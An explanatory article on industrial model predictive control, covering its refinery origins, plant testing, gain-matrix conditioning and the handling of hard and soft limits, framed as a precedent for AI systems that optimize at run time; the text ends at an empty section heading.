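# Industrial model predictive control as a precedent for AI systems that optimize at run time

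## What model predictive control does and where it came from

Model predictive control (MPC) is a way of running a plant or machine in which a computer chooses each action by predicting its results. At every control interval, typically a minute in an oil refinery, the computer uses a mathematical model of the equipment to search for the series of adjustments with the best predicted result. It carries out only the first adjustment, then takes new measurements at the next interval and solves the problem again. Engineers at Shell Oil and at the French firm Adersa developed the method independently in the 1970s, mainly for refineries and power plants, and it has since spread to chemicals, food processing, cars and aerospace.

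Most automatic controllers apply a fixed rule, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on below a set temperature. Model predictive control (MPC) is a form of run-time optimization, which means it searches for the best action while the system operates. Some AI designers cite MPC because they want machines that search for their actions within written safety limits. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) advised AI researchers to replace most reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with MPC. Others point to programs that already work in a similar way. According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the chess program AlphaZero picks its moves by looking ahead during play and does not use its trained policy directly.

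### The loop at one heater

In a fired heater, burners heat oil as it flows through tubes on its way to a distillation column, and the oil has to leave at a certain temperature. The fuel flow is a manipulated variable (MV), a quantity the controller may adjust. The outlet temperature is a controlled variable (CV), a result the controller must hold at a target or within limits. The temperature of the incoming oil is a disturbance variable, which the controller can measure but cannot change. Measuring it lets the controller add fuel when colder oil enters, before that oil reaches the outlet.

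The model describes how the outlet temperature responds to a change in fuel. *Process Dynamics and Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) gives a generic example whose numbers would suit a heater. One extra unit of input eventually raises the output by 5 degrees. Nothing happens for the first 3 minutes, the rise reaches 1.86 degrees after 10 minutes and 4.17 after 30, and it is practically complete after 80. The entire model of how this input affects this output is a list of 80 such numbers, one per minute.

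Each minute the controller compares the measured outlet temperature with its prediction. If the model predicted 351 degrees and the thermometer shows 349, the usual correction is to lower every future prediction by the same 2 degrees. This assumes that whatever caused the error will stay constant. The correction is crude, and Seborg and colleagues warn that it makes the controller respond too slowly to some kinds of disturbance.

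The controller next predicts the temperature. Fuel changes from the past hour have not yet had their full effect, so the controller first computes where the temperature will go if it makes no further move. It then considers possible new moves. If the model is linear, the controller can simply add their effects to this forecast, since doubling a move doubles its effect, and making a move five minutes later delays its effect by five minutes.

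Then the controller optimizes. In the simplest version it looks at one future moment, *J* minutes ahead, and picks the single move that would bring the temperature to its target exactly then:

move = (target − predicted temperature without a move) ÷ *S<sub>J</sub>*

Here *S<sub>J</sub>* is the rise that one unit of fuel has produced after *J* minutes. Suppose the temperature is steady at 10 degrees below target. With *J* = 10, the formula gives 10 ÷ 1.86, or about 5.4 units of fuel. With *J* = 30, it gives 2.4 units. The heater needs only 2 extra units in the long run, so the controller with *J* = 10 must reverse most of its first move, while the one with *J* = 30 starts close to the final answer. Seborg and colleagues simulated such a controller on a slower process and found the same trade-off. As *J* grew, the output approached its target more slowly and the input moved more smoothly.

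An industrial controller usually searches for the set of moves that keeps the whole predicted path close to its target without crossing the limits. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the controller predicts, and engineers generally set it long enough for all the planned moves to take full effect. The control horizon is the number of moves in the plan, after which the plan holds the manipulated variable constant.

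The controller then sends the first move to the plant and discards the rest, because they rest on a prediction that will be out of date when the next measurement arrives. Planning the later moves is still useful because a large first move may be right only if a later one partly reverses it, and the optimizer can find that combination only by planning both. Each time the controller plans again, the end of the prediction moves forward by one interval, so engineers call this a receding horizon.

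### Where the controller sits in the plant

An MPC controller in a refinery usually sends targets to lower-level controllers, which move the valves. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes a hierarchy in which each level passes targets to the one below and runs more often than the one above.

| Level | What it decides | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
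| Plant-wide optimizer | The best steady conditions for each unit of the plant | A day |
| Unit optimizer | The economically best steady state for one unit, sometimes from a more detailed model | An hour |
| Target optimizer, usually inside the MPC software | The best steady state within the limits that apply now | A minute |
| MPC's dynamic calculation | The next moves of the MVs toward that steady state | A minute |
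| Regulatory controls | Valve positions that hold flows, temperatures, pressures and levels at their setpoints | A second |

The regulatory controls are mostly proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loops, each of which corrects a single measurement based on its present error, accumulated past error and rate of change. At the heater, the MV is normally the setpoint of such a loop. The MPC controller specifies a fuel flow, and the loop adjusts the valve until the flow meter reading matches it.

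Almost every product that Qin and Badgwell surveyed used a target optimizer to recalculate the best steady state at each control cycle, even though a slower optimizer above it had already supplied one. A disturbance or a change by the operator can put the old target out of reach at any minute. The dynamic calculation then needs a new target that the plant can reach.

Before MPC, engineers filled the middle of this hierarchy with more PID loops, blocks that adjusted the timing of signals, and selectors that passed on the higher or lower of two signals. A selector might let the temperature loop set the fuel flow until a pressure loop's signal was lower. Arranging these parts to meet the plant's requirements was often hard when many variables affected one another, and MPC replaced them with a single controller.

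The regulatory loops stayed, and they remain far more common than MPC. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) judges that the loops' contribution is mainly technical, and that a significant economic gain usually requires another layer that optimizes their setpoints.

### Why plants wanted it

That gain comes from running close to limits. Suppose the refinery earns more for every extra barrel it sends through the heater, and the operator can adjust both the feed rate and the fuel. The oil must leave at or above a minimum temperature, and the burners can take only so much fuel. Throughput is then greatest when the fuel is at its maximum and the outlet temperature is at its minimum. This optimum lies at two limits, one for each adjustable quantity, and with twenty adjustable quantities it may well lie at twenty. Two Shell engineers, Prett and Gillette, pointed out in 1980 that the economic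 optimum of a typical process unit often lies at such an intersection of limits.

An operator cannot run the plant exactly at its limit. If the outlet temperature swings by 5 degrees, its target has to be 5 degrees above the minimum. If better control cuts the swing to 1 degree, the target can drop by 4 degrees, and the heat saved can warm more feed. In the papers that introduced Adersa's version of MPC, Jacques Richalet and colleagues argued that steadier control earns little in itself, and that the money comes from moving the setpoint closer to the limit. They reported benefits of $150,000 a year at one refinery column, from a larger flow of the light product, and combined energy savings of $220,000 a year at two columns of a PVC plant.

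A mathematical theory of optimal control already existed. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which built on Rudolf Kalman's work of the early 1960s, minimizes squared deviations from a desired state. It does this with a fixed rule that multiplies an estimate of the present state by a constant matrix. LQG had thousands of uses elsewhere, notably in aerospace, but little influence in refineries and chemical plants. The theory generally left out operating limits, so it was poorly suited to plants whose best operating point lies on several of them. It also needed a good model. An aerospace company could justify deriving one from physics, but process units differ so much from one another that the effort was hard to justify for each.

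Qin and Badgwell suspect that the culture of the industry mattered at least as much. Instrument technicians and control engineers had either never encountered LQG or thought it impractical. Limits alone may therefore not explain MPC's success. MPC also came with a cheap way to build models from plant tests, and its developers already worked in the industry.

### From a textbook idea to a quadratic program

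The receding horizon was older than any of the industrial products. Propoi described a moving-horizon controller in 1963, and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus set out nearly the whole loop, in which the controller measures the state of the process, computes the best future control very rapidly, uses the first portion for a short time, and then measures again. Industry's contribution was to run this loop on operating plants.

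Shell Oil first applied model predictive control in 1973 but did not describe its method publicly until the end of the decade. Richalet and colleagues published first, presenting software called IDCOM (for "identification and command") at a conference in 1976. IDCOM predicted each output as a weighted sum of past inputs and steered it along a smooth path toward the setpoint. An engineer could make the controller gentler by choosing a slower path. An iterative procedure computed the control moves and checked the limits as it went. The early applications included a power plant's steam generator, which responded faster at high load than at low load. The engineers varied the controller's time interval to keep a linear model usable.

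Shell's method, Dynamic Matrix Control (DMC), appeared in papers by Cutler and Ramaker in 1979 and 1980. It used lists of step responses like the heater's and found the moves by least squares, with a penalty on moving the MVs. On a furnace, it handled changes in inlet temperature better than the conventional arrangement of PID control and timing blocks. This first published form did not include limits. It hardly needed to optimize at run time, because engineers could invert the matrix beforehand and store the single row that gave the next move. Prett and Gillette later applied DMC to catalytic crackers, which break heavy oil into lighter products. Their version added an equation whenever an input came close to its limit. The equations therefore varied with the state of the plant, and the controller had to recompute part of the solution each time.

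In 1983 Cutler, Morshedi and Haydel replaced this improvisation with a quadratic program, which optimizes a quadratic function subject to linear limits. Their version, QDMC, included every limit on inputs and outputs in the problem. For a linear plant the problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a false optimum, and ordinary commercial software could solve it. In one test on a pyrolysis furnace, QDMC adjusted the fuel-gas pressure at three burners to control the temperature at three places while keeping the inputs within their limits. Shell reported good results on problems with up to 12 inputs and 12 outputs.

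Academic theory of model predictive control (MPC) largely came after its industrial use. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) remark in *Industry Engagement with Control Research* that MPC, unlike robust or adaptive control, did not grow out of theoretical work.

### How widely industry uses it

The standard count of model predictive control applications is now old. Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,600 through 1999, using data that vendors supplied from mid-1999 onward. This was over twice as many as in their survey five years earlier. Refining made up 67% of the applications that the vendors classified by industry. Only 93 applications, about 2% of the total, used nonlinear models, so the record from this period is almost entirely of linear models.

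The figure of 4,600 is a poor guide to the number of machines under MPC, because vendors decided for themselves what to count as an application. A single entry could be a controller for an entire chemical plant or an engine controller that a carmaker had installed in thousands of vehicles. The count also leaves out work that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont did themselves with licensed software, and systems that operating companies developed entirely in-house. The vendors had an interest in the result, and Badgwell had joined one of them, Aspen Technology, by the time the survey appeared. Still, the omissions make the total too low, and the predominance of refining fits the method's history.

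No comparable count for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, and recent research papers such as *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) still cite the 2003 survey. The closest thing to an update is a March 2018 opinion poll, in which the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control asked its 77 members to rate the practical impact of various control methods. Samad and colleagues report that, of the 66 who replied, 62% rated the current impact of MPC as high, compared with 91% for PID. MPC ranked above PID for future impact, at 85% to 78%. The poll measured the impressions of people with a professional stake in advanced control, not the number of installations.

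MPC has also spread unevenly. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) finds that PID still dominates industrial crystallization, an important step in making drugs, and that even conventional MPC is not yet widely used there. Commercial aircraft also still fly on PID loops, which Samad and colleagues attribute at least partly to the time certification takes. Refineries suit MPC better because engineers build each controller for a particular unit and can change it once it is running, and the unit's output can easily pay for someone on site to maintain it.

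### What makes the optimization explicit

An MPC controller contains a written statement of the problem it solves. Qin and Badgwell found that one general form approximately described every product in their survey. For a single MV and a single CV it comes to this:

- **Objective:** minimize the sum, over the horizon, of *Q*(*y* − *y*<sub>target</sub>)² + *T s*² + *R*(*u* − *u*<sub>target</sub>)² + *S*(Δ*u*)²
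- **Model:** the next state of the plant is a given function of its present state and the input *u*, and the CV, *y*, follows from the state
- **Limits:** *u* and its change per interval, Δ*u*, stay between fixed bounds, and *y* stays between its own bounds except for an overshoot *s*

The weights *Q*, *T*, *R* and *S* set the penalties for missing the CV's target, overshooting its limits, holding the MV away from its best value, and moving the MV quickly. A product may leave out some of these terms.

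Engineers can read each of the three parts and change it without rewriting the others. If the heater's tubes have worn thin, someone lowers a temperature limit, and the next solution uses the new limit with the same objective and model. The software also makes such changes on its own. When an operator takes the fuel-flow loop away from the controller, the controller treats the fuel as a disturbance instead of an MV, and a minute later it is solving a smaller problem with the same model. In the older arrangement of loops and selectors, the same change could mean redesigning the logic, because the priorities existed only in the way the blocks were connected. The three parts are still stated explicitly even where engineers solve the problem in advance and store the answers.

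A controller's behavior can be hard to foresee even when its parts are easy to read. The largest application in the 2003 survey, at an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs, or about 170,000 possible pairings of cause and effect. An engineer can look up any one pairing, but nobody can work out the controller's next move by reading the whole list. The parts also affect one another when the controller runs, because it applies the limits on its CVs to predictions. If the model understates how strongly the heater responds to fuel, every plan can stay below the maximum temperature while the oil goes above it. Seborg and colleagues warn more generally that inaccurate predictions can leave a plant worse off than it would be without them.

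## Building and testing the plant model

Engineers build the model for an MPC controller mainly by experiment. They move each MV, record how the CVs respond, and fit the model to the data. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou (2009) report in *MPC* that this work often takes more than half of a project's time, and that tuning the controller afterwards cannot make up for a poor model.

### The plant test

Engineers first run a short pre-test. They step each MV to see how long each CV takes to settle, and fix any problems this exposes, such as sticking valves, faulty instruments and badly tuned PID loops. The loops must be well tuned before the main test because most MVs are setpoints of those loops. A model of the heater therefore describes the heater and its fuel-flow loop together, so retuning the loop later changes the behavior the model has to describe.

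In the main test, according to Qin and Badgwell, engineers step each MV 8 to 15 times and monitor the plant around the clock for 5 to 15 days. Most software packages call for moving one MV at a time, or at most a few. The response should be at least six times as large as the background noise. If the heater's outlet temperature varies by 1 degree on its own, the fuel steps should move it by at least 6. Nobody may retune a PID loop during the test. Operators may intervene to avoid a critical situation, but they may not make correlated moves in several MVs, because the analysis could not separate their effects.

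The steps vary in length because short ones show how a response begins and long ones show where it ends. Darby and colleagues suggest lengths from 10% to 125% of the settling time, averaging about a third. For the heater, which settles in about 80 minutes, a dozen such steps would take a little over five hours. Testing 20 MVs like it one after another would take about four and a half days.

Ordinary operating records are a poor substitute for experiments on the plant. The MVs may hardly move in normal running, and when they do, an operator or a control loop is often reacting to a CV, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. But a good experiment disturbs production. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, note that the tests that produce the best data are also likely to push the plant past its operating limits. Some plants accept a few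 days of lower output or quality in exchange for a better controller.

Until the mid-1990s engineers usually made the steps by hand. Software then began to generate an irregular sequence of up and down steps for each MV, unrelated to the sequences for the others, so that several MVs could move at once. Since the early 2000s some tests have run with a controller switched on. In one method, the controller makes the test moves as large as it can while keeping the predicted CVs within limits, and it takes corrective action only when it predicts that a CV will cross a limit. The method needs a rough model to start from. Some engineers still prefer manual tests because they learn more about the plant from them.

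One plant test may not provide enough data for a model. *The importance of first-principles, model-based steady-state gain calculations* (Tran, Varvarezos and Nasir, 2005) describes a project on a crude-oil unit at the Petronas refinery in Melaka, Malaysia. The engineers completed a plant test in June, decided that the models might need more data, and ran a second test in July. They began switching the controllers on in September.

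For part of the model, the Melaka engineers used a physical simulation of the unit with more than 100,000 variables. They used it to calculate the effects on 13 product qualities, such as the flash point of kerosene, because laboratory results for these arrived hours late. Tran and colleagues argue that a model of this kind stays valid when the refinery switches to a crude oil that no test has covered, whereas a purely statistical model may not. Two of the three worked for Aspen Technology, which supplied the software. The simulation had errors, such as putting one temperature near the bottom of the column at 339°C when the plant measured 323°C.

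### From test data to a model

The standard step-response model predicts a CV by adding up the effects of past moves:

*y*(*t*) = *s*<sub>1</sub>Δ*u*(*t*−1) + *s*<sub>2</sub>Δ*u*(*t*−2) + … + *s*<sub>*N*−1</sub>Δ*u*(*t*−*N*+1) + *s<sub>N</sub>u*(*t*−*N*)

Here Δ*u*(*t*−1) is the change in the MV one interval ago, and *s*<sub>1</sub> is the response that a unit change has produced after one interval. The last term accounts for every change old enough to have had its full effect. The fitting software chooses coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and measured CV. A typical model has 30 to 120 coefficients for each pairing of an MV with a CV. With so many to fit, some of the noise in the test data ends up in the model, so most packages smooth the result.

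Many practitioners prefer a model with only three numbers. The gain is the final change in the CV per unit change in the MV, the delay is the time before anything happens, and the time constant is the further time the CV needs to cover about 63% of its change. For the heater, a gain of 5 degrees, a delay of 3 minutes and a time constant of 15 minutes reproduce the whole list of 80 coefficients:

temperature rise after *t* minutes = 5 × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*t*−3)/15</sup>), for *t* > 3

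At 10 minutes this gives 1.86 degrees and at 30 minutes 4.17, the same as before.

Forbes and colleagues explain the preference for simple models by noting that an expert usually builds the first version, but someone who isn't a control specialist often maintains it. That person can judge whether a 3-minute delay is plausible for this heater, and can correct it by hand if a plot shows the predicted change coming too late. Few people could spot a mistake in the 43rd coefficient of a long list. Simple models fit the data less closely, but Forbes and colleagues think the lower risk of large errors usually makes up for this.

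Darby and colleagues find that units which recycle material, reuse heat or contain PID loops typically behave in ways that require a more complex model, and that models made of long lists of coefficients remain popular for this reason. Engineers have other ways to check these models. For example, the flows into a vessel must balance the flows out, and physics often determines whether a gain is positive or negative. These checks don't make a fitted model reliable outside the range of the test, and neural-network plant models have the same weakness.

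### Correcting the model while it runs

Whatever form the model takes, its predictions will differ from the measurements. Most industrial controllers correct for this as the heater's controller does, by adding the latest prediction error, called the bias, to every future prediction. This can make up for a considerable model-plant mismatch, the difference between what the model predicts and what the plant does. Suppose the heater's true gain is 4 degrees per unit of fuel while the model has 5, and the target rises by 10 degrees. The controller adds 2 units of fuel and gets 8 degrees. The bias is now -2 degrees, so the controller adds another 0.4 units and gets another 1.6 degrees. The gap to the target falls from 10 degrees to 2 and then to 0.4. With one MV and one CV, such corrections converge as long as the true gain has the same sign as the model's and is less than twice as large.

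The bias handles disturbances less well. Adding a constant to every prediction assumes that the CV itself has shifted suddenly and permanently, as a miscalibrated thermometer might cause it to do. Many real disturbances enter on the input side and build up slowly. Suppose the fuel gas becomes weaker, with the same effect as losing one unit of fuel. Without any correction, the outlet temperature is 1.86 degrees low after 10 minutes and eventually 5 degrees low. At the 10-minute mark, the controller corrects for a permanent error of only 1.86 degrees. It responds sluggishly because it corrects for the rest of the error only as it appears.

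A constant bias doesn't work for a tank level. If an unmeasured inflow keeps raising the level, the error grows every minute and the correction is always too small. Aspen Technology's controller, DMC-plus, lets the engineer specify what fraction of the error to treat as a continuing drift. Qin and Badgwell report, however, that the right fraction is hard to choose and that control of noisy levels is often poor.

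A Kalman filter is a more general solution. It estimates the plant's internal state and can attribute an error to a disturbance at a particular place. Shell engineers in France wanted this for a reactor with four catalyst beds in series. Extra heat in the first bed will eventually reach the other three, but a separate bias on each bed's temperature cannot predict that. Only two of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey used a Kalman filter for feedback. Darby and colleagues later saw more products with this ability, but anecdotal evidence suggested that engineers were not using it much. The filter takes more work than subtracting the predicted value from the measured one, because someone has to decide where each disturbance enters.

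### When two CVs respond almost alike

Bias correction works well at the heater because an error in the gain changes only the size of each correction. With several variables, a modest error in one gain can reverse a correction's direction. Take a plant with two MVs, *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, and this model of their final effects:

CV1 = *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>

CV2 = *u*<sub>1</sub> + 1.05*u*<sub>2</sub>

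The four coefficients form the gain matrix, the table of how much each CV finally changes per unit change in each MV. Raising both CVs by 1 only requires setting *u*<sub>1</sub> to 1 and leaving *u*<sub>2</sub> at 0. Raising CV1 by 1 while holding CV2 still requires much larger moves. The two CVs differ only by 0.05*u*<sub>2</sub>, so *u*<sub>2</sub> has to be −20, and *u*<sub>1</sub> has to be 21 to compensate.

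Suppose the last gain is actually 0.95 instead of 1.05. CV1 rises by 1 as planned, but CV2 becomes 21 − 19 = 2 instead of 0. The controller measures this error and computes a correction from the same model. To lower CV2 by 2 without moving CV1, it raises *u*<sub>1</sub> by 40 and lowers *u*<sub>2</sub> by 40. In the real plant, this raises CV2 by 40 − 38 = 2.

| Round | Change in *u*<sub>1</sub> | Change in *u*<sub>2</sub> | CV2 afterwards (target 0) |
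|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21 | −20 | 2 |
| 2 | +40 | −40 | 4 |
| 3 | +80 | −80 | 8 |

The error doubles each time until an MV reaches a limit. It grows because the determinant is positive in the model (1 × 1.05 − 1 × 1 = 0.05) but negative in the plant (−0.05). Smaller corrections would slow the growth but not stop it. The heater's controller easily tolerated a gain that was 25% too high, but here a gain that is wrong by about 10% is enough to make feedback increase the error instead of reducing it.

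Engineers call a gain matrix like this ill-conditioned because small changes in the requested outputs produce large changes in the MVs. Such matrices are common because plants often have two measurements of nearly the same thing. Qin and Badgwell give the example of temperatures on neighboring trays of a distillation column, which rise and fall together whatever the controller does.

A normal plant test is a poor way to determine the sign. If a step in *u*<sub>2</sub> moves CV1 by six times the noise, it will move CV2 by 6.3 times the noise if the last gain is 1.05, and by 5.7 times if it is 0.95. A slow drift in the plant could hide that difference. A better experiment would raise *u*<sub>1</sub> by 20 and lower *u*<sub>2</sub> by 20 at the same time. CV1 would not change, and CV2 would fall by 1 if the gain is 1.05 or rise by 1 if it is 0.95. Darby and colleagues recommend combining moves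 like this, although the usual test design keeps the MVs' movements unrelated.

The target optimizer, which picks the steady state for the controller to approach, makes the problem worse. It searches for the most profitable point the model allows, and an error in the gains may look like an extra way to earn money. Darby and colleagues call these false opportunities "fictitious degrees of freedom" and find that the problem grows with the size of the controller. *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning*, by two engineers at the Burnaby refinery in Canada and a consultant (O'Connor, Siang and Elnawawi, 2022), warns that people often misread large, uneconomic moves as a sign that the model is inaccurate and repeat the plant test, which is unlikely to help.

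In slides about the same work, O'Connor and colleagues show how abruptly the targets can change. They lowered the upper limit on one CV from 1.1 to 1.0. With a well-conditioned matrix, the best moves for the two MVs went from −0.25 and 5.2 to 0.1 and 4.9. With an ill-conditioned matrix, the best moves went from 0 and 5 to 10 and 0.05.

### Discarding weak directions and penalizing moves

One remedy is to exclude changes that the controller can barely produce. Honeywell's controller splits the gain matrix into independent directions and measures the strength of each, known as its singular value. In the example, moving both MVs together has a strength of about 2.03, and moving them in opposite directions has a strength of about 0.025. If the software discards the weak direction, the request to raise only CV1 by 1 leads to MV moves of about 0.24 and 0.25, and both CVs rise by about 0.5. This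 is not what the engineer asked for, but the result is almost the same whether the last gain is 1.05 or 0.95.

The threshold for discarding a direction is hard to set, because one that is too low keeps troublesome directions and one that is too high removes small effects the controller needs. The right threshold also depends on the units and weights of the variables, since these change how strong each direction appears.

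DMC-plus instead uses move suppression, a penalty on changing the MVs. With a penalty of 0.01 on the square of each move, the example's first moves shrink from 21 and −20 to about 1.4 and −0.9. But because the penalty applies to the change in each interval, the controller may still move gradually toward the original answer as long as the request stands. Engineers raise the penalty until the MVs stop moving erratically in common situations. Qin and Badgwell knew of no theory that would give a penalty sufficient for all situations.

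### Repairing the gain matrix in advance

Engineers can instead change the gains before the controller goes into service. They must first decide whether the plant allows independent control of the two CVs. *Durable Model Predictive Control* (2010), a conference paper on refinery models, recommends using process knowledge to decide, so that the optimizer does not rely on freedom the plant lacks. If the two CVs measure the same thing, the engineer makes their gains exactly proportional. The optimizer then cannot control them separately, and when their limits conflict it gives up the less important limit. If the plant does allow independent control, the engineer can move the gains further from proportional.

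Doing this by hand is slow because each gain belongs to many pairings. O'Connor and colleagues use relative gain to measure how problematic a pairing of two MVs with two CVs is. The example's relative gain is 1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.05) = 21, and they consider 12 a reasonable maximum. In one small matrix, changing a gain from 6.1 to 6.6 lowered one pairing's relative gain from 61 to 11 but raised another's from 6.8 to 16.5.

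Their solution scales the gains so that the largest for each CV is 1, then rounds each gain to the nearest number in the series 1, 0.917, 0.840 and so on, in which each number is 11/12 of the one before. The ratios that determine the relative gain are then also powers of 11/12, so two CVs respond either in exactly the same proportion or in proportions different enough to keep the relative gain at 12 or less. No gain changes by more than about 4.35%, and one pass repairs every two-by-two pairing in a matrix of any size.

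O'Connor and colleagues tried this on simulated data for a debutanizer, a column that separates butane from heavier hydrocarbons. Eleven pairings exceeded the threshold at the start. Afterwards, the only pairings that did were those the procedure had made exactly proportional. The number of badly conditioned three-by-three blocks also fell from 34 to 2.

The column had an analyzer for heavy impurities in the top product and a temperature measurement that indicated the same impurities. As long as the two agreed, even the unrepaired model might cause no visible problem. But if the analyzer drifted, one reading could reach its upper limit while the other reached its lower limit. An optimizer with the unrepaired gains would then move the plant a long way, trying and failing to satisfy both limits.

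Rounding does not show whether a degree of freedom is real. In the example with the gain of 1.05, and with equal test steps for both MVs, rounding makes the two CVs' gains less proportional. The planned moves shrink to 12 and −11, but if the true gain is 0.95, CV2 still rises by 1.55 and feedback still makes it worse. If the test had given 1.04, rounding would have made the gains exactly proportional and removed the problem. O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge this risk and treat rounding as a first step, before engineers check the structure of the matrix against the process. They also cite a case at Mitsubishi in which engineers deleted a gain they thought insignificant and the controller became unstable.

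*Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control* (Harb, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps the engineer more closely involved. The method ranks the MVs by influence and picks out any MV whose effects can be at least 95% reproduced by combining those of higher-ranked MVs. It then adjusts that MV's gains until the combination reproduces its effects exactly. It may not reverse the sign of a gain, shrink one by more than 5%, or change any gain the engineer has marked as trustworthy. If a gain would change by more than 20%, the engineer decides whether to accept the result. Sometimes no adjustment meets all these conditions, and the method leaves the problem uncorrected.

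Harb and colleagues tested the method on a catalytic cracker with 13 CVs and 8 MVs. The full gain matrix had no problems, but when they removed one CV at a time, as might happen when a sensor fails, 4 of the 13 smaller matrices had problems. In one of them, the missing CV was the only one that distinguished the effects of two product flows. Without it, one flow had about 1.2 times the effect of the other on every remaining CV. The engineers set six as the most CVs the controller could lose before operators would switch it off, which makes 4,095 possible smaller matrices. A computer can check that many in advance, but the number grows quickly with the controller's size.

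### An analyzer fails

A controller can also check the conditioning at every interval, using the variables available at that moment. Grosdidier, Froisy and Hammann simulated the benefit in 1988 for IDCOM-M, a successor to the original IDCOM software. Qin and Badgwell describe their simulation of a catalytic cracker's regenerator, where air burns carbon off the used catalyst. The controller adjusted the feed oil, the recycled oil and the air to control the flue gas's composition and temperature and the catalyst bed's temperature.

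The oxygen analyzer then failed, which left only the two temperatures to control. They respond to the three MVs in very similar ways. The software's controllability supervisor detected that controlling both would be an ill-conditioned problem, so it followed a priority the engineers had set beforehand and controlled only the flue-gas temperature. When the researchers repeated the failure with the supervisor switched off, the controller moved the MVs erratically, to a degree that Qin and Badgwell call unacceptable.

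This is one failure in one simulation, and the paper presented the developers' own product. But the failure does show that a matrix can be safe with three CVs and unsafe with two of them, as Harb and colleagues found again 36 years later. This kind of supervisor depends on the model's gains, so it can detect two CVs that respond almost alike in the model but would miss a pair that responds alike only in the plant.

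Darby and colleagues find neither common remedy for the optimizer fully satisfactory. Checking parts of the matrix in advance takes a lot of time, and automatically discarding weak directions can have unexpected effects.

### What validation cannot cover

Before a controller goes into service, engineers run it against a simulated plant. They check how each controlled variable responds to disturbances and new targets, and what happens when the plant violates an important limit. They also change key gains and response times to see how much error the controller can tolerate. Next they connect it to the real plant without letting it act and compare its predictions with the measurements. They switch it on only after this comparison. Darby and colleagues estimate that this last stage takes two to three weeks, with 50% to 70% of the effort going into the models.

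These tests can cover only a small share of the situations that the controller may meet. Its behavior at any moment depends on which variables are at their limits. Each CV that the optimizer holds at a limit uses up one MV that would otherwise be free to move, so in a plant with 8 MVs and 13 CVs, 8 of the 21 variables normally sit at a limit. There are 203,490 ways to choose those 8, and each may be at its upper or lower limit, so there are about 52 million combinations. Testing each for one minute would take 99 years, although many of them could never occur in practice.

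Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, point out that one disturbance or a small change in a limit can switch the optimizer from one combination to another, and that this can happen at every execution. Each combination uses a different part of the gain matrix, so good performance with one is weak evidence of good performance with the next. According to Darby and colleagues, problems tend to start when the most effective MVs have reached their limits and the optimizer has to rely on weaker ones. Some combinations occur only at certain times of year, so the plant may not reach them until months after testing ends.

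## Writing the limits and deciding which give way

When a controller must keep a plant within many limits, sometimes no plan satisfies them all. The optimizer then returns no answer, but the plant still needs a fuel setting for the next minute. Qin and Badgwell describe this as a practical weakness of QDMC, the first version of MPC to put every limit into a quadratic program. A measured disturbance could make the problem impossible to solve, and QDMC had no clear way to recover.

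Later products let engineers specify how to treat each limit when limits conflict. The optimizer must not plan to cross a hard limit, but it can plan to cross a soft one if it adds a penalty to the objective. Engineers can also rank the limits by importance, so the least important give way first.

### Why MV limits are usually hard and CV limits soft

Every product in the 2003 survey let engineers set hard limits on the MVs, including limits on how fast they could change. These limits prevent violent moves and keep the regulatory loops in a range where they work. They rarely cause a conflict, because the controller chooses the MVs itself. If the fuel flow is within its limits, the controller can keep it there by leaving it unchanged. The exception is when the limits contradict one another, for example if someone lowers the maximum fuel flow from 10 units to 9 while the flow is at 10 and is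 allowed to change by only 0.2 units a minute.

The controller has no such freedom with the CVs. Suppose the heater is burning 8 units of fuel out of a possible 10, and the oil leaves at 352 degrees against a minimum of 350. Colder oil then enters, which would lower the outlet by 20 degrees. Each unit of fuel raises the outlet by 5 degrees, so the 2 remaining units recover only 10 of the 20, and the outlet can reach at most 342. If the minimum is hard, the problem has no solution, but if it is soft, the solution is to burn all 10 units and accept a shortfall of 8 degrees.

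A heater with fuel to spare can have the same trouble, because new fuel has no effect for 3 minutes. If the outlet has already dropped to 345 degrees, the next few predicted temperatures will be below the minimum whatever the controller does, and a hard limit that applies from the first minute leaves the optimization problem with no solution.

Forcing a CV back inside its limits can also destabilize a plant if the CV first moves the wrong way, which engineers call nonminimum phase behavior. The water level in a boiler drum is a common example. Cold feedwater makes steam bubbles in the drum collapse, so adding water lowers the level before raising it.

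A small example shows how this goes wrong. Let the CV equal twice the input of two intervals ago, minus the input of one interval ago. Raising the input from 0 to 1 lowers the CV to −1 for one interval, after which it stays at 1. Now suppose both start at 0 and a hard limit requires the CV to be at least 1 from the next interval on. Only a negative input can raise the CV that quickly, so a controller that enforces the limit one interval at a time sets the input to −1. An interval later, that −1 lowers the CV by 2, so the controller has to set the input to −3 to compensate. The following inputs are −7 and −15. The CV stays at exactly 1 while the input becomes more and more negative, until the input reaches its own limit and the CV drops sharply.

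If the limit is soft and the prediction extends well beyond the last planned move, the controller can set the input to 1, violate the limit for one interval, and meet it from then on. Three of the products in the survey offered hard limits on CVs, but Qin and Badgwell warn engineers to use them carefully, because of this instability and because a large disturbance can leave the optimization without a solution.

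The limits on MVs do not capture every physical limit of the equipment. For example, the heater's MV is the setpoint of a fuel-flow loop, and the valve may be fully open while the setpoint is still within its limits. Engineers therefore typically add valve positions as extra CVs. If a valve reaches the end of its travel, the software can add a temporary hard limit that stops the controller from moving the setpoint further in that direction.

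Some conflicts make the controller shut down. If more liquid flows into a tank than the outlet can remove, the level keeps rising and never reaches a steady state. DMC-plus requires such a level to stop changing eventually, and when it cannot find a plan that achieves this, it shuts down with a warning. Qin and Badgwell suggest replacing this requirement with a penalty. The controller would then keep running and come as close as it could to stopping the rise, and it might find a full solution a minute later if the disturbance had faded or an operator had widened a limit. But with a shutdown, operators learn at once that the level is out of control. For some controllers, theorists can prove that a problem with a solution now will still have one at every later step, but such proofs depend on assumptions about the disturbances.

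### How large a penalty has to be

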